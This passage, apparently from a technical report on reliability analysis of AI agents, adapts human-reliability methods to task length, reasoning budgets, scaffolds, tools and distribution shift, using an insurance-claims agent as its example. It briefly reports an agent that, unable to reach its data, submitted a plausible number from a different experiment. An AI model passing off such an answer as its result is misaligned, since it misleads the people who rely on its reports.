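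Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. In the example, the chance that both one-hour runs succeed averages (0.99² + 0.50²)/2 = 61.5%, the same as the success rate for one two-hour run. If the hazard rises within a task, two one-hour runs carry less total risk than one two-hour run.

By the same reasoning, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-run horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run one, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao's own analysis ruled out a constant or falling average hazard at the 95% level for all five leading models on METR's older tasks, and for three of five on the newer tasks. But when Zhao used all pairs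 of runs and only newer tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence was too weak to rule out a constant hazard for any of ten models.

These results also depend on assumptions that the data can't test. Zhao assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. If difficulty for AI increases faster than the time people need for a task, the same pattern would appear even if the hazard didn't rise as the agent worked. Zhao proposes testing the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping at successive stages.

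Agreement between runs matters for a fault tree even if its cause is unclear. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not help with the tasks it always failed.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The hazard can rise within a task when early mistakes cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that models were more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not remove the effect, but letting them reason before answering reduced it.

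A rise in an agent's error rate after its first mistake can change the failure rate only if the task allows some mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step wrong 1% of the time, rising to 5% after its first mistake. If a task of 100 steps allows no mistakes, the agent fails it 63% of the time, with or without the rise. If the task allows one mistake, the failure rate is 26% without the rise and 54% with it. A researcher who stops each run at the first mistake would therefore miss the effect.

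Tolerance for mistakes also changes how task length affects failure. With a steady 1% chance of error at each step and one mistake allowed, the agent fails 0.4% of ten-step tasks and 26% of 100-step tasks. The tenfold increase in length multiplies the failure rate by about 60, whereas under a constant hazard it would multiply it by at most 10.

An engineer can reduce the effect of length by checking the work between stages. The agent with a 2% failure rate at length 1 fails 87% of tasks of length 100. Suppose software divides such a task into ten stages, checks each one perfectly, and retries a failed stage once from a clean context. The agent has an 18.3% chance of failing a stage on one attempt, so its chance of failing the same stage twice is 0.183², or 3.3%, and its chance of failing the whole task falls to 29%. That figure assumes the second attempt is independent of the first, so the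 benefit would be smaller for an agent that fails certain stages every time.

### How many tokens to allow

A reasoning budget resembles SPAR-H's available time more closely than task length does, because a problem may need more reasoning than the budget allows. Models write out intermediate steps as text and build on them, so a model that has to stop early may give a wrong answer or none. Suppose 60% of an insurer's questions need 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 30% need 4,000 and 10% need 16,000. Suppose also that the model always fails when the budget is too small, and fails 2% of the time when it is large enough.

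| Budget in tokens | Questions cut short | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | 41% |
| 8,000 | 10% | 12% |
| 32,000 | None | 2% |
| 128,000 | None | 2% |

Each row has four times the budget of the row above. The first increase divides the failure rate by 3.5, the second by 5.9, and the third has no effect. A multiplier for "four times the budget" would therefore depend on how much reasoning the questions need. SPAR-H's comparison of time available with time needed handles this better than a fixed multiplier per token, but an analyst can't simply time the task on a trained crew, because the reasoning a question needs differs between models and often between runs.

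Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) tested larger budgets directly in *s1*. When their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which usually made it continue. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 50% to 57%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers, too few to fit a curve.

Token budgets can also distort the measured effect of task length. If every task has the same token limit, the longest tasks are the most likely to hit it, and an analyst may attribute failures to length that a larger budget would have prevented. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens before reporting its time horizon.

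### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In SPAR-H, extra time can only help, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) describes tasks on which models did worse as they reasoned for longer. In one, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but the question included an irrelevant probability about the fruits' varieties. Claude models became more distracted by such details with longer reasoning. OpenAI's o-series models resisted them but were misled when a question resembled a familiar problem.

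Longer reasoning also hurt performance on some tasks that contained no obvious distraction. When models had to predict a number from several facts, they sometimes started with a sensible guess but then relied on a misleading correlation. On logic puzzles with many constraints, all the models had trouble staying focused.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work. They also tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can have the opposite problem, as in the Shakespeare experiment, where irrelevant text led them to reason less.

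To find the best reasoning budget, an engineer has to run the same questions at several set budgets. Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones doesn't work, because models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so the long answers would contain more errors even if every extra token helped. If the failure rate falls and then rises again as the budget grows, a single multiplier for extra reasoning would give the wrong direction of effect over part of the range.

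Reasoning budget and task length also need testing together. If an engineer doubles both, the ratio of time available to time needed stays the same, and so does the SPAR-H rating. But under a constant hazard, a 2% failure rate would rise to about 4% because the agent has twice as many chances to fail. A larger budget may also lower the hazard, since reasoning makes a model less likely to repeat its earlier mistakes. An effect of length measured at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

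## Tools, scaffolds and the computing environment

A language model on its own can only write text, however large its reasoning budget. To look up a policy or pay a claim, it needs a scaffold, which some researchers call a harness. An insurer that changes the scaffold but keeps the same model can get a very different failure rate, and which of two scaffolds works better can depend on the model.

### What a scaffold does in one run

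*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps at which a scaffold affects a run. The table applies them to an agent that settles insurance claims and gives, for each step, an invented failure that could not occur in a bare model.

| Step | What the scaffold does | Failure it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the prompt | Adds the instructions, the claim and a list of tools | Two tools have similar names, and the model picks the wrong one |
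| Run a tool | Turns the model's text into a command | A small formatting difference makes the command invalid |
| Return the result | Adds the tool's output to the context | The document reader crashes and returns an empty page |
| Trim memory | Shortens the record of earlier steps | The shortened record omits an exclusion in the policy |
| Retry | Repeats a step after an error | The agent pays the same claim twice |
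| Stop | Ends the run at a time or step limit | Time runs out before the agent submits a correct answer |

Similar failures occur in published tests. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 once computed the right value but ran out of time before the scaffold collected its answer. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two scaffolds gave agents a different version of a program from the one the grader used, and the mismatch crashed the grader in 13 runs.

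Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems on a larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, and had a language model search some of the logs. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, agents also met one in 28% of successful runs.

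### Two models, two scaffolds

Several models on the leaderboard ran on two scaffolds each. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks on live websites. Its first scaffold, SeeAct, works from screenshots, and its second, Browser-Use, controls the browser through automation software. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 software faults to repair. Its first scaffold, SWE-Agent, was built for this kind of repair, and its second is a generalist scaffold. Each model in the table kept the same reasoning setting on both scaffolds. The ratios, calculated from the published accuracies, compare the second scaffold with the first.

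| Scaffolds compared | Model | Failure rates | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, Browser-Use | GPT-5 | 57.7%, 68.0% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| SeeAct, Browser-Use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.7%, 60.7% | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| SWE-Agent, generalist | o4-mini | 46%, 94% | 2.0 | 18 |
| SWE-Agent, generalist | Claude Opus 4.1 | 46%, 54% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Browser-Use raised GPT-5's failure rate and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, but in their results OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was an exception, solving 36.3% of tasks with Browser-Use and 30.3% with SeeAct. An engineer therefore can't safely infer which scaffold will work better from a model's developer.

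On the software tasks, o4-mini and Opus 4.1 both failed more often with the generalist scaffold than with SWE-Agent, but the odds ratio was 18 for one model and 1.4 for the other. A difference in base rates can't explain this gap, because the two models had the same failure rate with SWE-Agent.

Most of these results come from single runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a larger version of the software benchmark and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain most of Opus 4.1's eight-point difference on only 50 tasks, but not most of o4-mini's 48-point difference.

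Newer models show an even clearer reversal. Nadgir and colleagues gave agents 39 tasks that involve rerunning the code behind a scientific paper. With a scaffold called CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 failed none and GPT-5.4 failed 19. With another, OpenCode, Opus 4.6 failed seven and GPT-5.4 failed six. Switching from OpenCode to CORE-Agent therefore multiplied GPT-5.4's failures by 3.2 and eliminated Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 had a lower reasoning setting on CORE-Agent than on OpenCode, but on a third scaffold the same change in setting affected its score by only one task.

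A possible reason, based on the logs, is that GPT-5.4 read its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with OpenAI's own scaffold. Agents that turned to pictures after abandoning the original code passed only about half the time.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports a similar reversal on questions that require web search and reasoning. In one subset of the data, switching from the first of three scaffolds to the third lowered the odds of failure by a factor of 3.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.6 for GPT-5, but raised them by a factor of 2.3 for Claude Haiku.

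### Where scaffolds have a steadier effect

Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 software tasks, twice each, with a minimal scaffold and with a full one that compressed the context, retried failed steps and checked the agent's work. The full scaffold multiplied the failure rate by 0.73 for GLM-5.1, 0.81 for GPT-5.4 and 0.82 for Kimi K2.6. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a scaffold called "react" failed 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as a tool-calling scaffold on customer-service tasks, for all three models tested. With only 15 tasks per combination, each of those ratios comes from three or four extra failures.

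Multipliers may vary less when one scaffold mainly adds safeguards to another than when the two work in different ways. If so, a fixed multiplier might be reasonable for "no retries" but not for "uses OpenCode".

Zhang and colleagues claim more broadly that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable models. In their experiment, scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. But they had chosen models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which makes the variation between models small. They also count six cases in which changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of two models. Three of these depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one run in 200.

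In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by contrast, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 32% for the task and 2.7% for the model. A small share of variance can still reflect a useful difference, since two scaffolds used equally often, with failure rates of 50% and 60%, would explain only 1%. In this study, though, the choice among three scaffolds barely affected the solve rates of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, while Inkling's was 5.8 to 7.5 percentage points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.

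*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) offers weak evidence that a given scaffold changes scores by the same amount for every model. It fitted leaderboard scores by adding one number for the model and one for the scaffold, and this explained 98.9% of the variation. But the fit used about 16 adjustable numbers for 20 scores, so it would have been close even if many scaffolds suited some models better than others.

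### How many tools to offer

A tool list is easier to vary on its own than a whole scaffold. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% from a list of 640. The longer list multiplied the failure rate by 2.9 and the odds of failure by 3.4. In a separate test with tools from Alibaba Cloud, a list of 752 did not fit in the model's context, so the agent could not work at all, a limit that a multiplier fitted to shorter lists would not predict.

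Software can shorten the list of tools by showing the model only the likely ones. In *TRACER* (2026), showing 5 of 128 tools improved selection for three of four models, by 4.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4. But on a banking benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list. A shortlist can also cause failures, because the model can't choose a tool the software left out.

Tool descriptions matter too, but researchers have rarely separated their effect from others. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic that agents often pick the wrong tool when names are similar. In one example it gives, the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. Adding tools also lengthens the context, so an analyst who raised the estimated failure rate separately for each could count the same failures twice. Zhang and colleagues shortened the descriptions in their improved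 scaffold, but they also compressed the context and added retries. An insurer could isolate the effect of descriptions by rewriting them while keeping the tools and total length the same.

### Memory and processor limits

Agents that write and run programs also depend on the computer they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that tested one Claude model with one scaffold on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The engineers varied only the memory and processor limits, from the levels specified for each task to no limits. Under the strict limits, the system shut down a run as soon as it exceeded the memory limit.

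Removing the limits cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5% and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. These changes are similar in size but occurred mostly at different settings, so the drop in errors does not explain the whole gain. Tripling the limits cut errors to 2.1% without clearly changing the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, as agents began to use methods that needed more memory.

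The effect also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points.

The effect of a memory limit depends on the method a model chooses. On one statistical task, some models install a large set of software packages and always run out of memory before they write any code of their own. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs so much less memory that the limit doesn't affect them.

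### Conditions that make success impossible

A missing tool can make failure certain, as inadequate time does in SPAR-H. If an agent's document reader can't open a claim file and the agent has no other way to read it, clearer instructions won't help.

ATHEANA's sum over contexts can include such cases. If q is the share of runs in which success is impossible and p is the failure rate in the rest, the sum becomes:

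P(failure) = q + (1 − q) × p

Suppose the reader can't open 4% of files. All figures are invented:

| Task | Failure rate when the reader works | Overall failure rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the amount claimed | 2% | 5.9% | 3.0 |
| Decide whether the policy covers the loss | 20% | 23.2% | 1.2 |

The same fault multiplies the probability of success by 0.96 in both cases, but it triples one failure rate and raises the other by a sixth, so no single multiplier on failures describes it. In a fault tree, the engineer can enter "file unreadable" as a separate event and join it with an OR gate to "model fails on a readable file". A better model lowers the probability of only the second event.

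Tasks that no agent has ever solved may be impossible rather than hard. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. According to the Terminal-Bench release notes (2026), no task remained unsolved, and the largest gains came from tasks with wrong instructions, unsuitable resource limits or outside software that had changed. The agents' ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the results before and after the repairs. A defective test can therefore rank agents well but still give the wrong base rate.

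A fault that makes a task impossible for one model may not stop another. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' tasks, faulty links in the CORE-Agent setup cut agents off from their data. Opus 4.6 repaired the links and passed. GPT-5.4 found an empty folder, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. An analyst should set the failure probability to 1 only after checking that the agent has no other way to complete the task. The analyst should also record how the run failed, since an insurer would notice a run that stopped but might accept a plausible wrong number.

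### Comparison with displays, procedures and teamwork

An agent's list of tools and the results they return are its counterpart of a human operator's display. SPAR-H multiplies the probability of human error by 10 for a poor display, while the measured failure rate for agents was 2.9 times as high when they chose among 640 tools instead of 15.

Company rules supplied through the scaffold resemble written procedures, and a second model that reviews the work belongs with work processes. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a test of both, using four models on rules for banking conduct, with 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-flash-next failed 17.9% of cases when it had to search for the rules and 6.4% when the second model checked its work. The ratio of 2.8 is close to HEART's maximum of 3 for little or no independent checking, although the two setups also differed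 in how the model got the rules. The choice of scaffold had no detectable effect for deepseek-v4.1-flash.

SPAR-H analysts can rate a display as poor without knowing which crew will use it. They could not rate the CORE-Agent scaffold without knowing the model, because it was the best scaffold tested for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4. HEART comes closer, since one of its conditions is a mismatch between how the operator and the designer picture the system. For AI, an analyst would have to rate the model and scaffold as a pair, and measuring the pair's failure rate directly is simpler.

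### Where the component ends

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give statistical support for treating the scaffold as part of the AI component. They reanalysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on the log-odds scale and estimated how reliable each benchmark's rankings are, where 1 is perfect. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 across benchmarks for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but only from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models across scaffolds. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because more tasks provide no information about how a model would do on an untested scaffold.

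A new scaffold therefore needs its own base rate. Multipliers are better suited to conditions that vary while the component stays the same, such as a tool that is sometimes unavailable or a computer that runs short of memory at busy times. The request limit that cut Ezell and colleagues' customer-support agent off from the order history is one such condition, but switching the agent to different order-handling software would create a new component.

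Terminal-Bench applies a similar rule to its own releases. From version 4.0, developers must rerun their agents if the tasks, prompts, tools or computing resources change. They can regrade the existing runs if only the grading changes, and keep the old results if only the documentation changes. An insurer could adopt the same rule for its claims agent if it stores complete records of its test runs.

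A component can also change without any action by its owner. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. A service that passes requests to several providers could also send successive calls to copies of a model running at different numerical precision. The insurer should record which version and provider handled each run, and regularly repeat a fixed set of test claims to detect unannounced changes.

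## Inputs unlike those a model was trained on

An insurer's model can fail more often when the claims change, even if the model, scaffold and computer stay the same. After a flood, for example, many claims might arrive as blurred phone photos or on a regional form that the model has never processed. This is called a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

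The closest human counterpart is experience and training. SPAR-H multiplies the error probability for diagnosis by 10 when the operator has little relevant experience, and HEART's largest multiplier, 17, is for unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation. An analyst can judge an operator's experience from training records, but developers rarely publish a language model's training data, so the analyst usually can't tell whether a claim form is new to the model. The analyst can instead treat the insurer's own test set as the familiar inputs.

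Public benchmarks are a risky choice for this purpose. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* suggests that models may score too well on the original wording of older benchmarks because the questions were in their training data. A base rate measured on such questions would be too low, which would make any multiplier calculated from it too high.

### Changed mixes, degraded inputs and new tasks

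Sometimes only the mix of familiar inputs changes, for instance when an insurer starts to receive more handwritten notes. The analyst can then calculate the overall failure rate from the rate for each kind of input and the new proportions, without a multiplier.

Degraded inputs are familiar inputs that have become harder to read, such as a photo taken in rain or a message full of typing errors. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on altered French text. At the higher of two intensities, keyboard typos lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 percentage points. A four-point loss would nearly double a failure rate of 5% but only raise one of 30% to 34%. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones from the same family, but the quality of their predicted probabilities did not necessarily decline less. An insurer that has a person review claims when the model's confidence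 is low should therefore check the confidence scores on degraded text too.

New kinds of task can make failure almost certain. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), two fine-tuned models solved every problem of the kind they had trained on. On problems that combined familiar operations in new ways, LLaMA3-8B solved 8.52% and Qwen3-14B solved 0.01%. Neither solved any of the even less familiar problems. Laumann and Rasmussen's proposed rule for operators, that failure is certain when training does not match the task, fits these results better than any multiplier. But the tasks were artificial and the training was narrow, so the results don't show how often a general-purpose model would meet such a problem.

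### A line on the probit scale

For many less extreme shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar inputs predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They tested each model on data like its training data and on shifted data, such as satellite images from later years or photos from new wildlife cameras.

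They plotted the results on the probit scale, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 97.7% has a probit of about 2. On this scale, the results for each shift often lay close to a straight line:

probit(accuracy on shifted inputs) = a × probit(accuracy on familiar inputs) + b

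The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, and tested on a newly collected version, and for 98.4% among 162 models trained on satellite images. Old and new designs usually lay on the same line, and longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along it.

The line implies that the multiplier for a shift depends on how good the model is. Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A model that fails on 10% of familiar inputs is 90% accurate, and the probit of 90% is 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which corresponds to a failure rate of 22%. The table shows the same calculation for other models, and for a shift with a slope of 0.7 and no fixed change.

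| Failure rate on familiar inputs | Failure rate if a = 1, b = −0.5 | Failure ratio | Odds ratio | Failure rate if a = 0.7, b = 0 | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 43% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 22% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.2% | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.5% | 15 |

Better models have larger multipliers, although they still fail less often on the shifted inputs. Using odds instead of probabilities reduces the differences between models but doesn't remove them. An engineer who measured a multiplier of 2.2 on an old model and applied it to a new one with a 1% failure rate would predict a 2.2% failure rate on the shifted inputs instead of 3.4%. With the slope of 0.7, the same mistake would give 1.8% instead of 5.2%.

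Miller and colleagues show how a slope could arise in a simple case. Suppose the inputs in each of two classes form a bell curve around a centre, and a model separates the classes with a straight boundary. The probit of the model's accuracy is the distance from a centre to the boundary divided by the spread of the inputs. If fog shrinks these distances to 0.7 of their original size and leaves the spread unchanged, it multiplies every such model's probit by about 0.7. This case has a slope but no fixed change, so it does not explain every line they observed.

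Where a line holds, an analyst could store a and b for a shift instead of a multiplier, and use the same two numbers for many models. That is closer to a reusable condition effect than anything found for scaffolds or scattered instructions. But someone has to measure a separate line for each shift.

### Language models on and off the line

For some shifts in text, models' performance on the shifted inputs also follows a line when plotted against their performance on inputs like those they were trained on. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that language models pretrained on different collections of text fell on the same line when fine-tuned for question answering or text classification.

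The results in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) include one shift that roughly follows this pattern and one that doesn't. The researchers fine-tuned models on 128 examples from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The unfamiliar tests compared here are MNLI, which is the same task with more varied texts, and PAWS, which pairs sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The ratios below, calculated from the published accuracies, compare each with SNLI.

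| Model | SNLI failure rate | MNLI failure rate | Ratio | PAWS failure rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 13B | 19.6% | 38.6% | 2.0 | 45.2% | 2.3 |
| OLMo2 7B | 9.4% | 29.3% | 3.1 | 35.4% | 3.8 |
| OPT 30B | 3.9% | 14.0% | 3.6 | 50.3% | 13 |
| OLMo2 32B | 2.0% | 15.9% | 8.0 | 30.4% | 15 |

On MNLI, the ratio rises as the failure rate on familiar inputs falls, as the probit line predicts. On PAWS, OPT 30B does no better than chance, although it beats OLMo2 7B on SNLI. The figures are averages of only three training runs, and some varied widely. For example, OLMo2 7B's accuracy on MNLI had a standard deviation of 11 points.

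Boglioni and colleagues also followed the models through fine-tuning. They predicted each version's score on unfamiliar tests from its accuracy on familiar inputs, then asked whether versions that beat the prediction on one test also beat it on another. For some pairs of tests they did, but for other pairs, versions that beat the prediction on one test tended to fall short of it on the other. The same pair could give opposite results for different models. An insurer therefore can't assume that a model that handles a new regional form well will also handle handwritten letters well.

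*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered problems at five levels of severity. The last two columns are calculated from its results:

| Model | Failure rate, unaltered | Failure rate, hardest level | Failure ratio | Change in probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2% | 35% | 17.5 | −1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 54% | 9.0 | −1.66 |
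| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 59% | 5.4 | −1.45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 28% | 59% | 2.1 | −0.81 |

The failure ratio is again largest for the best model. The change in probit is similar for the three strongest models, but this may be a coincidence. Accuracy fell gradually up to the fourth level and sharply at the fifth, which included problems with impossible premises. All the models failed nearly all of those problems. A risk analyst should treat an impossible premise as a separate event in the fault tree, like a file that the agent's document reader can't open, instead of averaging it with milder changes.

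In the largest study of real changes in use, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained 81 models on real user prompts and tested them on prompts from later periods, other groups of users or other places. The study doesn't report failure rates. Instead, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. Across 192 such shifts, the models lost an average of 73% of the comparisons, and 88% when the shift was between user groups.

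The 73% loss rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the rival's answer, not the share of answers that were wrong. If both models answer correctly but the rival writes more clearly, the judge may prefer the rival every time. The study is good evidence that models benefit from training on prompts like those they will receive, but an analyst can't derive a multiplier from it.

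### When the better model does worse

The line also has exceptions among image models. In one test, models looked for tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from their training data. Miller and colleagues reported that among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, some scored about 50% on the new one and others scored 95%. For photos with added random noise, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. In their theory, the line can also fail to hold when an attacker chooses the shift in inputs.

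Sometimes models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on unfamiliar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of the tumour models many times. In nearly every group of models, longer training tended to raise accuracy on familiar hospitals and lower it on the new one. They found similar reversals, to differing extents, in four of five other datasets. A model may learn a cue, such as the background of a photo, that predicts the answer in familiar data but misleads elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies another cause, which is that models memorise mislabelled examples and rely on irrelevant features.

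An average can hide such a reversal. In the earlier example of two models that read insurance files, the model with the better average on the office benchmark failed twice as often as the other on handwritten notes.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups of inputs on which better models did worse. Such groups sometimes made up more than half of the shifted data, even where better models did better on the dataset as a whole. A search like this can pick out chance patterns, but some of the groups have a clear medical meaning. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. A model might fail at other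 hospitals, for instance, if it has learned to associate a disease with a marking that only one hospital prints on its X-rays.

The choice of test data may also make the line look more general than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks showing the line leave out harmful changes in misleading cues. A hospital or insurer should therefore check the failure rate for each important group before relying on a line fitted to averages.

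Labels for new inputs often arrive late. An insurer, for example, may need weeks to establish the correct decision on a claim. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* describes a way to estimate accuracy in the meantime, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer on familiar and on shifted inputs. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement often follows nearly the same line, so engineers can estimate a and b without labels. In question-answering tests, the average error was 3.5% of the true score on Reddit texts and 6.3% on Amazon texts. The models have to make sufficiently different mistakes, which required starting the last layer of each from different random values.

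*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods of predicting accuracy on shifted data fail when the mix of groups changes and the model relies on a misleading cue tied to those groups. High average accuracy is also least reassuring under these shifts.

### A failure bound for each input

Uncertainty wrappers estimate the failure probability from the conditions of each input while the system is running. Kläs and Sembach introduced them in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). A wrapper is separate software that surrounds a model and doesn't need access to its internal workings. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the procedure:

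1. Engineers list the conditions that could affect the input, such as rain or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one.
2. They run the model on labelled inputs. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of questions about the conditions that sorts the inputs into groups with different failure rates.
3. They count the failures in each group on new data that represents the intended use, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level.
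4. During operation, the wrapper measures the conditions and looks up the bound for the matching group. It also estimates the chance that the system is outside its intended scope, for example from a car's GPS position, and combines the two estimates.

The amount of data limits how low the upper bound on the failure rate can be. If a model fails on none of a group's n inputs, the bound at 99% confidence is 1 − 0.01^(1/n). That is 8.8% for 50 inputs and 2.3% for 200, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 4,600 inputs. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) used this confidence level for a model that identifies blood cells. It removed groups with fewer than 200 data points for one cell type and fewer than 50 for the others.

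A decision tree can group inputs by combinations of conditions without a multiplier for each condition or a rule for combining them. If rain affects pedestrian detection only beyond 15 metres, the tree can group distant pedestrians in rain separately. Testing every combination of eight three-level conditions would take about 1.3 million inputs at 200 per combination. The tree needs far fewer because it splits a group only where the data show a useful difference.

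These splits create abrupt changes, so a pedestrian 14.9 metres away might get a much lower failure bound than one 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated street scenes. All five softened the jumps, and random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. But the smoother methods were slower and harder to interpret, and some components of the score got worse.

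Underestimating a model's failure rate matters more for safety than overestimating it. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) therefore separately reports overconfidence, the part of the error that comes from underestimation.

A wrapper's bound holds only if the inputs in use resemble the data used to calculate it. If the engineers collected data only in light rain and their sensor reports only "rain" or "no rain", the wrapper will apply the light-rain bound in a storm. An insurer could measure scan resolution, handwriting and missing pages, but it would have no measurement to detect a kind of claim that nobody had anticipated.

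### Modelling what the system will meet

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes describing the whole operating environment with probabilities. For a driverless train, the description covers tracks, signals, weather and people near the line. The modeller specifies how often each feature occurs and how features depend on one another, such as how temperature depends on the season. Software then calculates how likely each combination of features is. Engineers can use these probabilities to draw test cases in realistic proportions, decide how many they need, and reweight the results of earlier tests.

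If tests match the proportions of real-world conditions, few of them will cover rare conditions. If 1% of journeys take place in thick fog, 1,000 representative tests will include about ten in fog. Even if the model passes all ten, the upper bound on its failure rate in fog is 37% at 99% confidence. Engineers would do better to run several hundred extra tests in fog and give each one less weight when they calculate the overall failure rate.

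For systems with a few numerical inputs, *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) suggests recording a neural network's failures in a table with a row for each range of input, such as temperatures of 70 to 72 degrees and 72 to 75 degrees. Each row would contain the number of operating cycles, an error factor that expresses the uncertainty, and the parameters α and β of a beta distribution for the failure probability. The distribution's mean is α/(α + β).

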